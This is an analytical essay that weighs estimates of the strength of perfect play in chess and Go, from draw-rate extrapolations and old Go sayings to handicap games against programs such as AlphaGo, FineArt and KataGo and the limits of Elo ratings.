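Evenly matched players draw more often the stronger they are. If chess is a draw, two perfect players would draw every game, so the rating at which the draw rate would reach 100% is an estimate of the rating of perfect play. In 2018, Rutman plotted draw rate against rating for both humans and engines, and the line reached 100% at 5,237.

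Rutman called this a stab at a lower bound. A draw rate can't go above 100%, so the curve should flatten as it gets close, and perfect play could then be much higher. In *is there a maximum theoretical elo*, a discussion on Lichess where the graph's author also presented it, another poster recalled an article that put the rating at which players draw every game at 3,700 to 3,800. The published estimates cover that whole range:

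| Source | Data and method | Rating at 100% draws |
|---|---|---|
| Rutman | Humans and engines, straight line | 5,237 |
| megamau, in *Perfect play* | CCRL engines, straight line | 4,400 |
| megamau, in *Perfect play* | Same data, parabola | Below 4,400 |
| Laskos | Komodo against itself | 3,700–3,800 |

Part of the difference comes from which games people include. Mismatched opponents draw less often because the stronger side wins more. The poster megamau first selected programs whose opponents had similar ratings on average, then selected individual games between programs within 20 points of each other, which lowered the estimate slightly, to 4,400. Combining humans and engines may also have affected Rutman's line, since the two groups' ratings are only loosely linked and people sometimes agree to early draws.

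Games between similar engines lower the estimate, because the engines share blind spots and so draw more often. The parabola fitted megamau's data better than the straight line, but Laskos thought this was mostly because many engines above 3000 were related, and he preferred an estimate of 4,400. Komodo playing itself is the extreme case, and it gives the lowest figure in the table.

An estimate of perfect play's rating can depend more on the shape of the curve than on the data. Suppose engines draw 60% of their games at 3000 and 70% at 3400. A straight line through these points reaches 100% at 4600. An S-shaped curve through the same points, in which the odds of a draw grow by a constant factor for every 400 points of rating, reaches 99% only at about 6800 and never reaches 100%. Both curves fit the two points exactly, and even many scattered points from the middle of the range wouldn't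 be enough to choose between them.

Newer results count against Rutman's lower bound. The line doesn't reach 100% draws until more than 1,400 points above Stockfish 17.1, but Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* already describes near-100% draw rates between top engines in long games from the normal starting position. In late 2020 Stockfish 12, at about 3700 on CCRL's blitz list, had lost only 13 of 1,390 games. In correspondence chess, the 33rd world championship final had 126 draws and no decisive games, according to a poster in *ELO rating*, another Lichess discussion. So the draw rate seems to have risen faster than the line and levelled off well before 5,237. After one such result, Graham Laight suggested in *Chess is a Draw* a maximum of around 3,700, after years of expecting one well over 4,000.

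But players can draw every game without playing perfectly, as Muller pointed out in elpapa's thread. A poster in *the rating of a perfect player* supports this with human chess, where players rated 2700 already draw often with each other, yet top engines score close to 100% against them. This makes 3,700 a weak upper bound on the rating of perfect play, just as 5,237 is a weak lower bound.

Lyudmil Tsvetkov, in the same thread as Muller, put perfect play far above 6,000. Tsvetkov expected engines to keep getting better at judging positions and to win more games with each improvement. Engines have kept improving, but their rating gains have shrunk. Against version 17, Stockfish 18 won four times as many game pairs as it lost, but gained at most 46 Elo points. On the Computer Chess Index at 60 seconds a game, Stockfish gained about 90 points a year between versions 10 and 14, and only about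 16 a year between versions 14 and 18. At the slower rate, gaining 2,000 points would take 125 years.

In November 2020 Laskos stopped giving any general figure for the perfect engine. Laskos now thought the limit depends on the openings, the other players in the pool, how the rating formula treats draws, and what "perfect" means. That seems a better lesson than any of the numbers. A limit found by letting Komodo play itself could be right for those games but far too low for a pool of different engines playing from unbalanced openings.

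## What Go professionals guessed before strong programs existed

Nearly all the chess estimates rely on engines, either to judge moves or to supply ratings. Go players had no engine that could do this until 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol. Before then, they imagined a game against God and asked how many handicap stones the best human would need. The usual answer was three, or four if the player's life depended on it.

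### Where the two figures come from

Both figures appear, more or less, in *EZ-GO*, a 1996 strategy book by Bruce and Sue Wilcox. Bob Myers (2005) quotes the passage in *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, taking it from another Go player, AshleyF. In it, the Wilcoxes write that most estimates put God "three ranks above top professionals", and that one professional reportedly wouldn't bet his life against God without a four-stone handicap.

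Neither figure is attributed to a named person. The passage doesn't identify who made "most estimates", and the Wilcoxes report the four-stone remark only as hearsay. The familiar saying that a top professional would take three stones against God is repeated without a book, interview or date as its source. This evidence shows that Go players were repeating figures like these by 1996, but not that any leading professional gave one after careful thought.

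"Three ranks" is also ambiguous, because amateur ranks are about one handicap stone apart, while professional ranks are much closer together. Three professional ranks would be only 1 to 1.5 stones, which would fit poorly with a professional asking for four. The Wilcoxes probably meant amateur ranks, which would make their figure match the saying.

### How far three stones was

Professionals played each other with handicaps, so they had some idea of how much a three-stone handicap was worth. At 13 points a move, it is worth 32.5 points, and a four-stone handicap is worth 45.5.

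Smith (1908), in *The Game of Go*, describes how Japanese professionals once set these handicaps. The Go Academy, a state institution founded in the early 1600s, sorted them into nine degrees about half a stone apart. A first-degree player received two stones from a fourth-degree player, three from a seventh-degree player and four from a ninth-degree player. Four was the most that one professional could give another. (The smallest steps in Smith's account don't quite work. With a gap of one degree the weaker player moves first, and with a gap of two the weaker player places a stone and the stronger player then moves, which comes to the same thing.)

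On this scale, a champion who needed a four-stone handicap against God would be as far below God as the lowest-ranked professional was below a player of the ninth degree. Smith counts only nine people who reached that degree in about three hundred years.

By a later rule of thumb, about three professional ranks equaled one stone. The eight steps from first rank to ninth add up to about 2.7 stones, so if God were three stones stronger than the champion, that gap would be slightly larger than the one between the champion and the weakest professional. With the Academy's wider spacing, three stones would cover only the gap between the ninth degree and the third. Either way, the guess means that God would beat the champion about as thoroughly as the champion beats someone near the bottom of the profession.

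The strength of top professionals also changed over time. Smith argues that established players made promotion harder for newcomers, and that everyone improved through practice even when their ranks stayed the same. A seventh-degree player of 1908 might therefore have equalled an eighth- or ninth-degree player of a century or two earlier. That is a difference of half a stone to a full stone, so the same saying could describe noticeably different gaps in different generations.

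### The extra stone for a life

A fair handicap gives each player an even chance, and nobody would want to bet their life on even odds. Go masters had long spoken of staking their lives on a game. Smith describes a game before the shogun in which a nobleman said aloud that Honinbo Sanyetsu would lose. Sanyetsu stopped playing and replied that masters staked their lives, if necessary, on a contest. He won, even though he had turned down the one-stone handicap his rank entitled him to.

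One extra stone doesn't make a player much safer, at least by amateur standards. Players in Myers's discussion gave figures from about 65% to 83% for how often someone one stone stronger wins an even game. An extra handicap stone should give roughly the same advantage. If three stones made the game against God fair, a professional who staked their life on a four-stone game would still have a 17% to 35% chance of dying. Myers understood the American Go Association's rating system to give a player two stones stronger a 97% chance of winning. For the professional to be that safe with four stones, the fair handicap would have to be about two.

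However, these percentages may not apply to a champion playing against God. Weaker players' results vary more, and only the champion would make mistakes in this game, so one extra handicap stone could decide the result much more reliably. In that case, three stones for a fair game and four for a safe one would be consistent with each other.

A professional who asked God for four stones could have been allowing for nerves as well as for God's skill. In Sorin's discussion *3 stones handicap against AI* (2019), a poster called Kirby passed on the idea that the right handicap is roughly what the weaker player thinks it is. If the difference in skill calls for three stones but Black believes it calls for four, Black may play so timidly that White has a good chance of winning even at four.

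### Myers's calculation

In December 2005, Myers tried to base an estimate on the winning moves that professionals find when they review a game.

Myers began with two equal professionals, who each win half their games. Commentators often point to a move that would definitely have won the game for the loser, and Myers assumed that they could find one in half of all lost games. A player who had this analysis during the game would win half of the games they would otherwise lose, which would raise their score from 50% to 75%. Professional analysis is therefore stronger than professional play by the difference in skill that produces a 75% score.

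Myers first used the American figure of 83% for a one-stone difference. He treated 75% as roughly one stone, and suggested that if God's lead over professionals was four times as large, God would be four stones stronger.

Other posters thought 83% was too high. Alex Weldon pointed out that if taking Black without komi makes up for a one-rank difference, it should also be worth a rank between equal players. He didn't believe this advantage would win him five games out of six against an equal. He also cited results in which players won about 65% of even games against opponents one stone weaker.

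The next day Myers switched to 67% for one stone and 83% for two. Since 75% is halfway between them, analysis was now worth 1.5 stones. He then assumed that God's lead over professionals was three times the lead that analysis had over play:

3 × 1.5 = 4.5 stones

As a handicap, that is five stones, since the first counts as only half.

Myers thought the factor of three would be fairly uncontroversial, but he gave no evidence for it and had tried a factor of four the day before. The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

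| Win rate for one stone | Value of analysis, in stones | God's lead at 3 times | God's lead at 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83%, using the Elo curve | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 83%, rounded as Myers did | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 67% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

Weldon's argument doesn't settle which row is best. Taking Black without komi is worth only half a move, so a player should win less often with it than with a full stone. But Weldon also expected to win two-thirds of his games when he took two stones against a player one rank stronger, which is an advantage of about half a stone. Odds of 2 to 1 for half a stone imply odds of 4 to 1 for a full stone, or 80%, which is close to the American figure he was criticizing. The 65% from actual results is better evidence for the lower figure than his argument is, but those results came from amateurs.

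### Sigaty's objection

Dave Sigaty questioned the assumption that reviewers find a clear win in half of all lost games. He had watched professional analysis on Japanese television for a year and a half, and he thought the reviewers found improvements but found clear wins far less often than that. If reviewers find a clear win in only one lost game in five, a player with the analysis would score 60%. If a one-stone advantage gives a 67% score, the analysis is worth about 0.6 stones, and three times that is only 1.7 stones.

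A perfect reviewer, however, would find many missed wins. When komi includes a half point, one colour can force a win from the empty board, so whenever that colour loses, its player must have given up a winning position. If each colour wins half the time, this happens in at least half of all games, however strong the players are. If the loser had a winning position at some point in every game, the player with perfect analysis would score 100%, and Myers's method would not give a finite number of stones.

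Sigaty also objected that a better move for White shows only that White could have done better. Black could have done better before that, and White before that, back to the first move. This objection doesn't by itself refute the calculation, because only one player in Myers's imagined match benefits from the analysis, and the opponent would still miss the same chances.

But it does make the missed wins hard to count. White often has a winning move only because Black made a mistake earlier, and the reviewers have to judge whether White would still be ahead at the end of the game. They rely on professional knowledge, and the accuracy of that knowledge is part of what the calculation is meant to measure. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a player with professional analysis at every turn would improve many moves, not just the deciding one, and might score more than 75%. Most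 of the 4.5 stones come from the factor of three anyway, and Myers could not check that factor by reviewing games.

### Mistakes that nobody could see

Professionals could find many of their mistakes after a game. If a player had misread a fight, someone could show the correct sequence and everyone could follow it to the end. Mistakes in judgment were much harder to find when both players and all the reviewers shared them.

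Two posters in Sorin's discussion disagreed about how much this matters. One, moha, thought reading (working out sequences of moves in advance) decides 99% of top games, and that champions read only half a move or so deeper than other top professionals. Bill Spight replied that reading may decide these games largely because the players share assumptions about which moves to consider and how to evaluate positions. One professional makes a mistake and the opponent immediately makes another that cancels it out. An opponent without those assumptions might have exploited the first mistake.

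Shared mistakes are a good reason to doubt any estimate based on professional games alone. If both players misjudge the same move, neither the result nor a review by colleagues with the same training will reveal the mistake. Comparing the champion with weaker professionals won't reveal it either if they make the same mistake.

Small mistakes are hard to see even when players don't share them. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that a top professional may read out two very different continuations, each leading to a win by seven to nine points, and have no reliable way to choose between them. A reviewer would probably overlook five mistakes of 0.2 points each, although together they lose a full point. Over 100 moves, an average loss of 0.2 points per move would add up to 20 points, about the value of a two-stone handicap.

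Players sometimes treated professional habits as evidence of perfect play. In the forum discussion *If God played Go, where would He play Black's first move* (Alcadeias, 2014), Kirby guessed that God would open on the 3-4 or 4-4 point (the numbers count lines from the two nearest edges). Kirby chose these points because professionals usually opened there, and didn't want to claim to understand the game better than they did. Another poster, ericosman, objected that professionals had never played 4-4 until about 1950, so the same reasoning would once have ruled it out.

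The objection's history was wrong. Spight cited a game from 1838 in which both players used the 4-4 point, and another poster, fanfan, mentioned diagrams with 4-4 stones in a book published in 1349. But the objection doesn't depend on that history. A move's popularity is weak evidence that it is perfect, because professional fashions in the opening change while the best moves stay the same. Programs later exposed some of these habits, such as professionals' reluctance to invade a corner early at the 3-3 point.

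Shared weaknesses can be large. Smith repeats an account of the Ryukyu Islands, which adopted the Japanese system of degrees soon after the Academy opened and then lost touch with it. Around 1880, a second-degree player from the Japanese province of Satsuma visited the islands and easily beat players with a local rank of fifth degree. The islanders had therefore overrated themselves by more than three degrees, or at least 1.5 stones, which they couldn't have discovered by playing each other.

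Japanese players also told Smith that nobody in China was as strong as a first-degree professional in Japan. If so, China's best player was more than four stones weaker than Honinbo Shuyei, Japan's only ninth-degree player at the time. The Japanese players had an obvious interest in saying this and may have exaggerated. But the best player in a whole community could evidently be several stones weaker than the best players elsewhere, and before 2016, professionals guessing how far they were from perfect play had no stronger player to test themselves against.

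## How programs changed the Go estimates

AlphaGo gave professionals the stronger opponent they had lacked, but its 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 didn't show how much stronger it was. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* describes the last game as close until the very end. Commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, and Lee resigned only after 280 moves. A professional could still believe that the program was slightly stronger than the best human and that a perfect player would be about three stones stronger than either.

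That became harder to believe around New Year 2017, when a newer version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Gu Li, who lost to it, wrote that AlphaGo had "completely subverted the control and judgment of us Go players" (Fortune, 2017). Another player quoted in the article met Ke Jie, then world number one, after Ke lost to the program, and said he was a bit shocked and kept repeating that it was too strong.

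In May 2017 Ke lost all three games of a match against Master in Wuzhen, China. He began the first game on the 3-3 point, an opening that AlphaGo favoured and people rarely played (Hassabis and Silver, *AlphaGo's next move*, 2017). After the second game, he said that AlphaGo had seemed close to human a year earlier but now played like "the God of Go" (Fortune, *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again*, 2017).

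Neither these remarks nor the results show how large the gap is. The Elo formula gives an infinite rating difference when one player wins every game. Ke lost the first game in Wuzhen by half a point, but AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so that score doesn't measure the gap.

### Three stones between versions of AlphaGo

David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, said in Wuzhen that DeepMind had measured the handicaps its versions could give each other, according to Okun, who reported from the event. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the professional Fan Hui in 2015, could give four stones to the best earlier programs. AlphaGo Lee, which played Lee Sedol, could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

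If the three-stone gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master meant the same for humans, Master would already have been about as strong as professionals had estimated God to be. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. In *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, forum user pookpooi read ratings of about 3,700 for AlphaGo Lee and 4,800 for Master off DeepMind's chart, which makes each of the three stones worth about 366 points. AlphaGo Lee would then be roughly two-thirds of a stone better than Lee Sedol, and Master at least three stones better.

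Silver warned that the stones might not convert in this way, and professionals suggested that one reason was AlphaGo's tendency to play slackly when it was ahead. With three extra stones, a program that calculates its chances as if the players were equal will rate its win as almost certain. It can then lose many points with little change in that rating, until a stronger opponent catches up. A human who knew that White was stronger would guard the lead. Master may also have been unusually good at beating AlphaGo Lee in particular, since it had trained on games that earlier versions played against themselves.

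An amateur experiment with KataGo shows how large this distortion can be. In *KataGo*, Vargo (2020) matched the program against a weakened copy of itself. White ran 1,600 or 8,000 playouts (simulated continuations) per move, and Black ran 35. That made Black about as strong as an early version of another program, Leela Zero, which Vargo took to be roughly professional strength. David Wu, KataGo's creator, then released a change that made KataGo play more cautiously when it received handicap stones, and Vargo repeated the tests.

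| White's playouts | Handicap | Score, White–Black, before the change | Score, White–Black, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 3 stones | 24–11 | 7–28 |
| 8,000 | 5 stones | 6–4 | 0–10 |
| 8,000 | 3 stones | – | 4–6 |

At 8,000 playouts, White could give slightly more than five stones to the original Black but slightly fewer than three to the cautious version. The cautious Black used the same network and searched no more than the original. The samples are small, but the change is too big to explain by luck.

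Wu had expected a change in this direction. Professionals also tend to play safely when they receive stones, so he thought the first set of tests probably overestimated the handicap that KataGo could give them. He added that tests after the change might still overestimate it. A similar correction could easily reduce AlphaGo's three stones to two.

### Two stones against professionals

Games between programs and people avoid this problem. By late 2017, even games had little left to reveal. kris (2017), in *FineArt on FoxGo server (almost) unbeatable*, reported that FineArt, which the Chinese company Tencent developed, had lost only one of 100 games against 9-dan accounts, and that loss was to Ke Jie. Handicap games were more informative:

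| Program and opponent | Date | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineArt v professionals | January 2018 | Two stones, online | FineArt won 30 of 34 |
| FineArt v Li Qincheng | November 2018 | Two stones, apparently with 7.5 komi to White, two hours each | Li won |
| HanDol v Lee Sedol, game 1 | December 2019 | Two stones, 7.5 komi to White, two hours each | Lee won |
| HanDol v Lee Sedol, game 2 | December 2019 | Even | HanDol won |
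| HanDol v Lee Sedol, game 3 | December 2019 | Two stones, 7.5 komi to White | HanDol won |
| FineArt v professionals | Undated, described in August 2026 | Two stones, online, one minute a move | FineArt wins about 90% |

The January 2018 figures come from the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*. Ke was one of FineArt's opponents that month. He lost in 77 moves and admitted that FineArt was as strong as he was even after giving him two stones.

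FineArt's record is consistent. Thirty wins in 34 games is 88%, close to the 90% that Nate Morse gives, and Morse puts the rate only slightly lower against the very best players. With 34 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 95%, but all of that range is well above half. Two stones were therefore too few for a fair game under those conditions. At 366 Elo points a stone, a 90% score is worth about one stone more, so the fair handicap would be about three. (That rate comes from AlphaGo's games against itself, so it is only a rough guide.)

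The conditions favoured the program, though, because a minute a move leaves little time to check a complicated fight. But FineArt may have resigned some games that it would have won. Uberdude (2018), in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*, inferred from its behaviour that it resigns if it hasn't made up enough ground by about move 100.

Professionals did better in the slower games, and with a smaller head start. Li played FineArt as part of a Tencent tournament, after beating Ke. John Fairbairn, a poster in Uberdude's thread, believed Li still had to give White 7.5 points of komi. That would have reduced his advantage from 19.5 points to about 12, slightly less than the value of one full move. Uberdude thought Li had deliberately steered into a sprawling early fight. The aims were clear and the reading was within human reach, so FineArt had no chance to catch up slowly through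 its better judgment of the whole board.

Lee Sedol had the same 12-point head start in the first and third of his games against HanDol, a program from the South Korean company NHN. HanDol had beaten five of the country's best players in January 2019 (Korea Times, 2021), and Lee had just announced his retirement, saying that he felt helpless against programs. According to 여's report on the first game for Korea's MyDaily, Lee attacked more than players with a head start usually do. HanDol's estimate of its winning chances had reached 30% before it misread a ladder, a zigzag chase that beginners learn early, and it resigned after 92 moves.

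HanDol won the even game smoothly, then won the third game in 181 moves. According to Uberdude in *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019), it misjudged the first corner fight in the third game too, but had caught up by around move 100. In the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020), Lee says that HanDol isn't particularly strong in handicap games and that some younger professionals would have beaten it.

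Professionals won two of three slow games with a head start of about 12 points, but only about one in ten fast games with about 19.5. Three games is a small sample, and a blunder that HanDol shouldn't have made decided one of them. Still, the contrast is a reason to doubt that the fast games show how large a handicap a well-prepared professional would need. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo described KataGo's earlier two-stone results against professionals as overwhelming, but the article doesn't give a score or the time limits.

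There is much less evidence at three stones. *FineArt playing on Fox with 2-4 Handicaps against 9d players* (event_horizon, 2017) mentions a few two- and three-stone games between FineArt and professionals, most of them inactive or low-rated. Master won slow four-stone games against Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones in its matches. Huang was surprised to lose with such a large handicap, but he is an amateur. A series of slow three-stone games against leading professionals would have tested the old guess much better than any of these results.

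### Whether three stones was too few

The handicap games led to one revision of the old guess. If programs can give professionals two stones or more and still make mistakes, a perfect player should be able to give more.

In Go, one can do this addition in points. The point loss of a move is the amount by which it lowers the final score its player could have forced. Black's final margin is therefore the value of the starting position to Black, minus all of Black's point losses, plus all of White's. If a human and a program are evenly matched at some handicap, the human must be losing that many points more than the program. It follows that

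human's total point loss = fair handicap in points + program's total point loss

A perfect player loses no points, so the left-hand side is also the handicap that would make a game against perfect play fair. This assumes that the human and the program would each lose as many points against a perfect player as they do against each other. They might not, since a program giving handicap stones may take risks that a perfect opponent would punish, and a perfect player might choose moves that are harder for the human to answer.

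Suppose the program is one full stone, or 13 points, short of perfect play. In fast games, the fair handicap against FineArt seems to be about three stones, or 32.5 points. Adding the 13 points gives 45.5, a four-stone handicap, so the old guess of three would be too low. In slow games, the fair handicap may be only two stones, or 19.5 points, as Shin Jinseo's 2–1 win over KataGo in July 2026 suggests. The total is then 32.5 points, which matches the old guess.

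Professionals may have meant a smaller gap when they spoke of three stones. In Vargo's discussion, Bill Spight recalls that professionals used to value a handicap stone at 10 points. His statistics from professional handicap games, compiled in 1976, gave about 13¾. At 10 points a stone, a three-stone handicap without komi is worth 25 points, which would be too low even by the calculation for slow games.

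### Morse's estimate for KataGo

These estimates depend on how many points the program itself loses. People have suspected for years that programs lose very few. Ke compared Master to God in 2017, and the International Go Federation wondered in 2018 whether programs were getting close to "Go God". In an August 2026 interview with Lantz, Morse said he was pretty confident that KataGo is within one full stone of perfect play, which he counts as about 14 points. He would be surprised if a perfect player gained more than komi (7 to 8 points) against it over a whole game, though he is less sure of that.

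If each side makes 120 moves, KataGo can lose an average of only about 0.12 points a move to stay within a total loss of 14 points, and only about 0.06 to stay within 7.5.

Morse bases the estimate mainly on how programs play each other. At Shin's level, he says, a one-point mistake is almost severe. When KataGo plays itself, it can barely win, and the loser falls behind in steps too small to blame on any one move. In one such game, Morse thought KataGo had missed a clever tactical move about 50 moves ahead, which eventually won the game by two points. The person who ran the game checked the program's analysis and found that the losing side had included the move in its calculations. It played into the move because that line offered the most complicated chance of avoiding a one-point loss.

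This argument is flawed because two copies of a program share their blind spots, as professionals did before 2016. Suppose Black makes a move that loses five points, but only if White finds one particular reply, and neither copy considers that reply. White plays elsewhere and gives the five points back. The final score is the same as if neither mistake had happened, and KataGo's estimate of the score never changes. In a game that ends with a half-point margin, each side could therefore have lost almost no points, or 50. Morse's example has the same problem, because the analysis used to rule out an oversight by KataGo also came from KataGo.

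Programs have blind spots of this kind. After the first HanDol game, a poster called Tryss reported in *Lee Sedol v HanDol* that KataGo overlooked Lee's 82nd move, part of the same fight that HanDol had misread. Researchers have also trained programs to exploit a class of positions that KataGo misjudged. Morse says that retraining has dealt with the most obvious of these and that he fully believes many others exist. In commentaries on his own games, Shin has sometimes called KataGo's recommended move an error.

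Morse has a partial reply. KataGo can barely beat other leading programs either, and they don't have exactly the same blind spots. Uberdude found that Leela Zero took a few thousand playouts to detect the danger in the fight that HanDol misread. If KataGo often lost five or ten points in ways that other programs could detect, some of them should be beating it easily. But these programs learned in similar ways, mostly by playing themselves, so they probably share many blind spots. Close games between them therefore put a limit only on how much they lose through mistakes that at least one of them can punish.

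Morse also has in mind a perfect player who doesn't know which positions KataGo will misjudge. Such a player would punish every mistake KataGo made but wouldn't seek out positions likely to cause one. This makes a small gap more plausible but doesn't fully answer the objection, since large unseen mistakes might also come up in ordinary play.

Vargo's tests give another reason for caution, at least about the 2020 version of KataGo. Increasing its playouts from 35 to 8,000, nearly eight doublings, was worth slightly less than a three-stone handicap, or about 0.3 stones per doubling. At that rate, three or four more doublings would have gained another full stone, which is the most that Morse thinks today's stronger version could improve. The gain per doubling probably shrinks, as it does in chess, but it would have to shrink quickly for Morse to be right.

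One could test this by giving one copy of KataGo a hundred times as much search as the other and adjusting komi until they won equally often. If the deeper copy could give 10 points, the shallower one would be losing at least 10 points a game. A small difference would support Morse but wouldn't prove the point, because some blind spots remain even after a great deal of search. According to Uberdude, HanDol had run two million playouts when it misread the fight against Lee.

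## Which perfect player, and against whom?

A perfect player who knew KataGo's weaknesses could beat it by a larger margin than the perfect player Morse has in mind. The choice of perfect player matters even more in chess, where many very different ways of playing count as perfect.

### Four players

Suppose a player can look up the correct result of any chess position, as if a tablebase covered all 32 pieces. A move is correct if it keeps the best result the player can force. There are at least four ways to use this information:

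| Player | In a won position | In a drawn position | In a lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any winning move | Any drawing move | Any move |
| Fast | A move that wins soonest | Any drawing move | A move that loses latest |
| Engine-guided | The winning move that a chosen engine prefers | The drawing move it prefers | The move it prefers |
| Opponent-aware | The best move against this opponent | The best move against this opponent | The best move against this opponent |

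The random, fast and engine-guided players are all perfect. The random player may take a long time to win, but it can't put off winning forever, because every correct move must keep a win possible under the fifty-move rule.

The opponent-aware player knows how likely its opponent is to make each response in any position, and it chooses the move that maximizes its expected score. It may not be perfect, because it will make a losing move if that move sets a trap that this opponent always falls into.

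If chess is a draw, the random and fast players get the same results from the normal starting position. They choose moves in the same way until the opponent makes a losing mistake, and then they both win. The difference between them matters only in games that start from a lost position, where holding out longer gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake.

### Why a perfect player might mostly draw

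White has 20 possible first moves. On the forum LessWrong, cosmobobak, who writes a chess engine that ranks about twelfth in the world, treats all but two of them as draws. The random player would then choose among 18 moves, so it would have only a one in nine chance of advancing the king's or queen's pawn two squares, as most strong players do. It might later move a knight out and back or give up a pawn for nothing, as long as the position stayed a draw.

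These moves don't lose, but they make the opponent's task easier. According to cosmobobak, engine competitions use openings in which the favoured side is about as likely to win as to draw, and engines evaluate such positions at about +1 pawn. So suppose one pawn is the border between a draw and a win. If Stockfish is 0.8 pawns ahead, it has to give up about 1.8 pawns of advantage to reach a lost position, but if it is 0.8 pawns behind, giving up 0.2 is enough.

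The random player would probably let Stockfish get ahead, whereas a player who wanted to win would try to keep it behind. When the random player has an advantage, most of its moves still draw, including those that throw the advantage away. As its position gets worse, fewer moves draw, so it is forced to play well. It can spend most of a game close to losing without ever reaching a lost position.

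cosmobobak puts Stockfish 17's chance of beating itself from the normal starting position below 1%. If the random player won 1% of its games against Stockfish and drew the rest, it would score 50.5%, which is a lead of about 3 Elo points. A player that never made a mistake could therefore have almost the same rating as Stockfish.

### Perfect players in a solved game

Nobody can test this in full chess, but *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014) tested something similar in a simpler game. In nine men's morris, each player places nine pieces and removes an opposing piece by forming a row of three. Perfect play leads to a draw. Gévay and Danner calculated the correct result of every position and built perfect programs that differed in how they chose among drawing moves.

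One program treated all drawing moves alike, as the fast player does. The others ranked drawn positions by the kind of ending that best play would lead to, and aimed for the highest-ranked draw they could force. In one ranking, an ending scored higher if a larger share of the positions with the same numbers of pieces were wins. The other ranking compared how many pieces each side had. When these programs aimed for an ending with six pieces against three, their opponents almost always made a losing mistake before reaching it.

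The opponents were an ordinary engine at four strengths and people with the title of master on a games website. The table gives the share of games that each perfect program won:

| Opponent | All draws alike | Ranked by share of wins | Ranked by piece count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, 0.1–0.2 million positions a move | 17% | 57% | 52% |
| Engine, 0.2–0.4 million | 21% | 42% | 51% |
| Engine, 0.4–0.8 million | 17% | 28% | 36% |
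| Engine, 0.8–1.6 million | 12% | 25% | 32% |
| Website masters | 23% (11 of 47) | 50% (18 of 36) | – |

A perfect program can't lose this game, so the other games were draws. Under the Elo formula, the results against masters put one perfect program 83 points above its opponents and another 191 points above them. The programs played few games against people, but each match against the engine had at least 200, and the programs that ranked draws won more often at every strength.

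The simpler ranking did better at three of the four engine strengths. Gévay and Danner also won more games by lowering the rank of one type of ending by hand. Evidently, no single way of choosing among perfect moves is best, even in a game this small. In chess, the engine-guided player would vary with the engine, its version and its thinking time.

### Could the gap be thousands of points?

cosmobobak expects the random and opponent-aware players to be thousands of Elo points apart when measured against an opponent such as Stockfish. The opponent-aware player would choose the lines that Stockfish handles worst, and would even make a losing move if it knew that Stockfish would miss the reply.

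The random player scores at least half against Stockfish, so the gap can be this large only if the opponent-aware player beats Stockfish in almost every game. If the lead were 2,000 points, Stockfish would draw about one game in 50,000.

That could easily happen if Stockfish always made the same move in the same position. With two options at each of 40 moves, the opponent-aware player could choose among about a trillion games. If Stockfish made a losing mistake in only one in a million of them, the player would still have about a million ways to win. It could repeat one of them every time and have an infinite lead, but that lead would mostly measure how predictable Stockfish is.

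Regan's top-class standard, which assumes slightly randomized moves, avoids this problem. Even an opponent-aware player could be rated at most 191 points above an engine that meets the standard. If Regan is right that the best engines meet it, no player could be thousands of points above them.

No match has tested either view. Stockfish draws almost every game against itself, which shows that it rarely loses in ordinary play, but a player that knew its opponent would look for unusual positions. A gap of thousands of rating points is believable for a fixed engine. The arithmetic and the nine men's morris results give little reason to expect such a gap for an engine that varies its moves, though the nine men's morris programs didn't know their opponents' particular weaknesses.

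### Why one rating can't describe these players

Opponent-aware players can beat each other in a cycle. Suppose A has trained to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A, and each scores 75% against its target. By the Elo formula, a 75% score implies a 191-point gap, so A would have to be rated 191 points above B, B 191 above C, and C 191 above A. No ratings can satisfy all three, because A would be 573 points above itself.

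A rating system will still give these players ratings, but the ratings depend on who plays whom. If A and C never meet, A ends up 382 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would score 90% against C. A would actually score 25%. If instead A and B never meet, B is rated highest and A lowest, although nobody's play has changed. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that whenever no set of ratings fits all the players' true chances against each other, at least two schedules of games lead to different final ratings.

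Cycles do occur in ordinary chess. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) examined a billion human games and found that cycles are most common among players with mid-range ratings and become rarer toward the top. This makes the ratings of strong players somewhat more trustworthy, but those players hadn't trained to exploit one particular opponent.

A perfect player can't be part of such a cycle, because it never scores below 50% against any opponent if the two play White equally often. Its rating can still be misleading. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) showed that a player who narrowly beats everyone can get a lower rating than one who crushes weak opponents.

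A perfect player doesn't necessarily have the highest possible rating. For example, suppose a perfect player scores 55% against both Stockfish and an opponent-aware player designed to beat Stockfish, and the opponent-aware player scores 99% against Stockfish. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings that best fit these results put the opponent-aware player 89 points above the perfect player, even though it scores only 45% against the perfect player.

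Chess programs that start without a piece provide a real example. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, trained a version called LeelaQueenOdds to play without its queen. The reported order of strength is roughly:

Stockfish > LeelaQueenOdds > LeelaQueenOdds without its queen > strong humans > Stockfish without its queen

Stockfish is stronger than LeelaQueenOdds when both start with all their pieces. But when the programs play without a queen, strong humans usually lose to LeelaQueenOdds and easily beat Stockfish. Giving each program a single rating and assuming that a missing queen lowers every rating by the same amount would therefore produce another cycle, because Stockfish would still have to be the stronger program without a queen.

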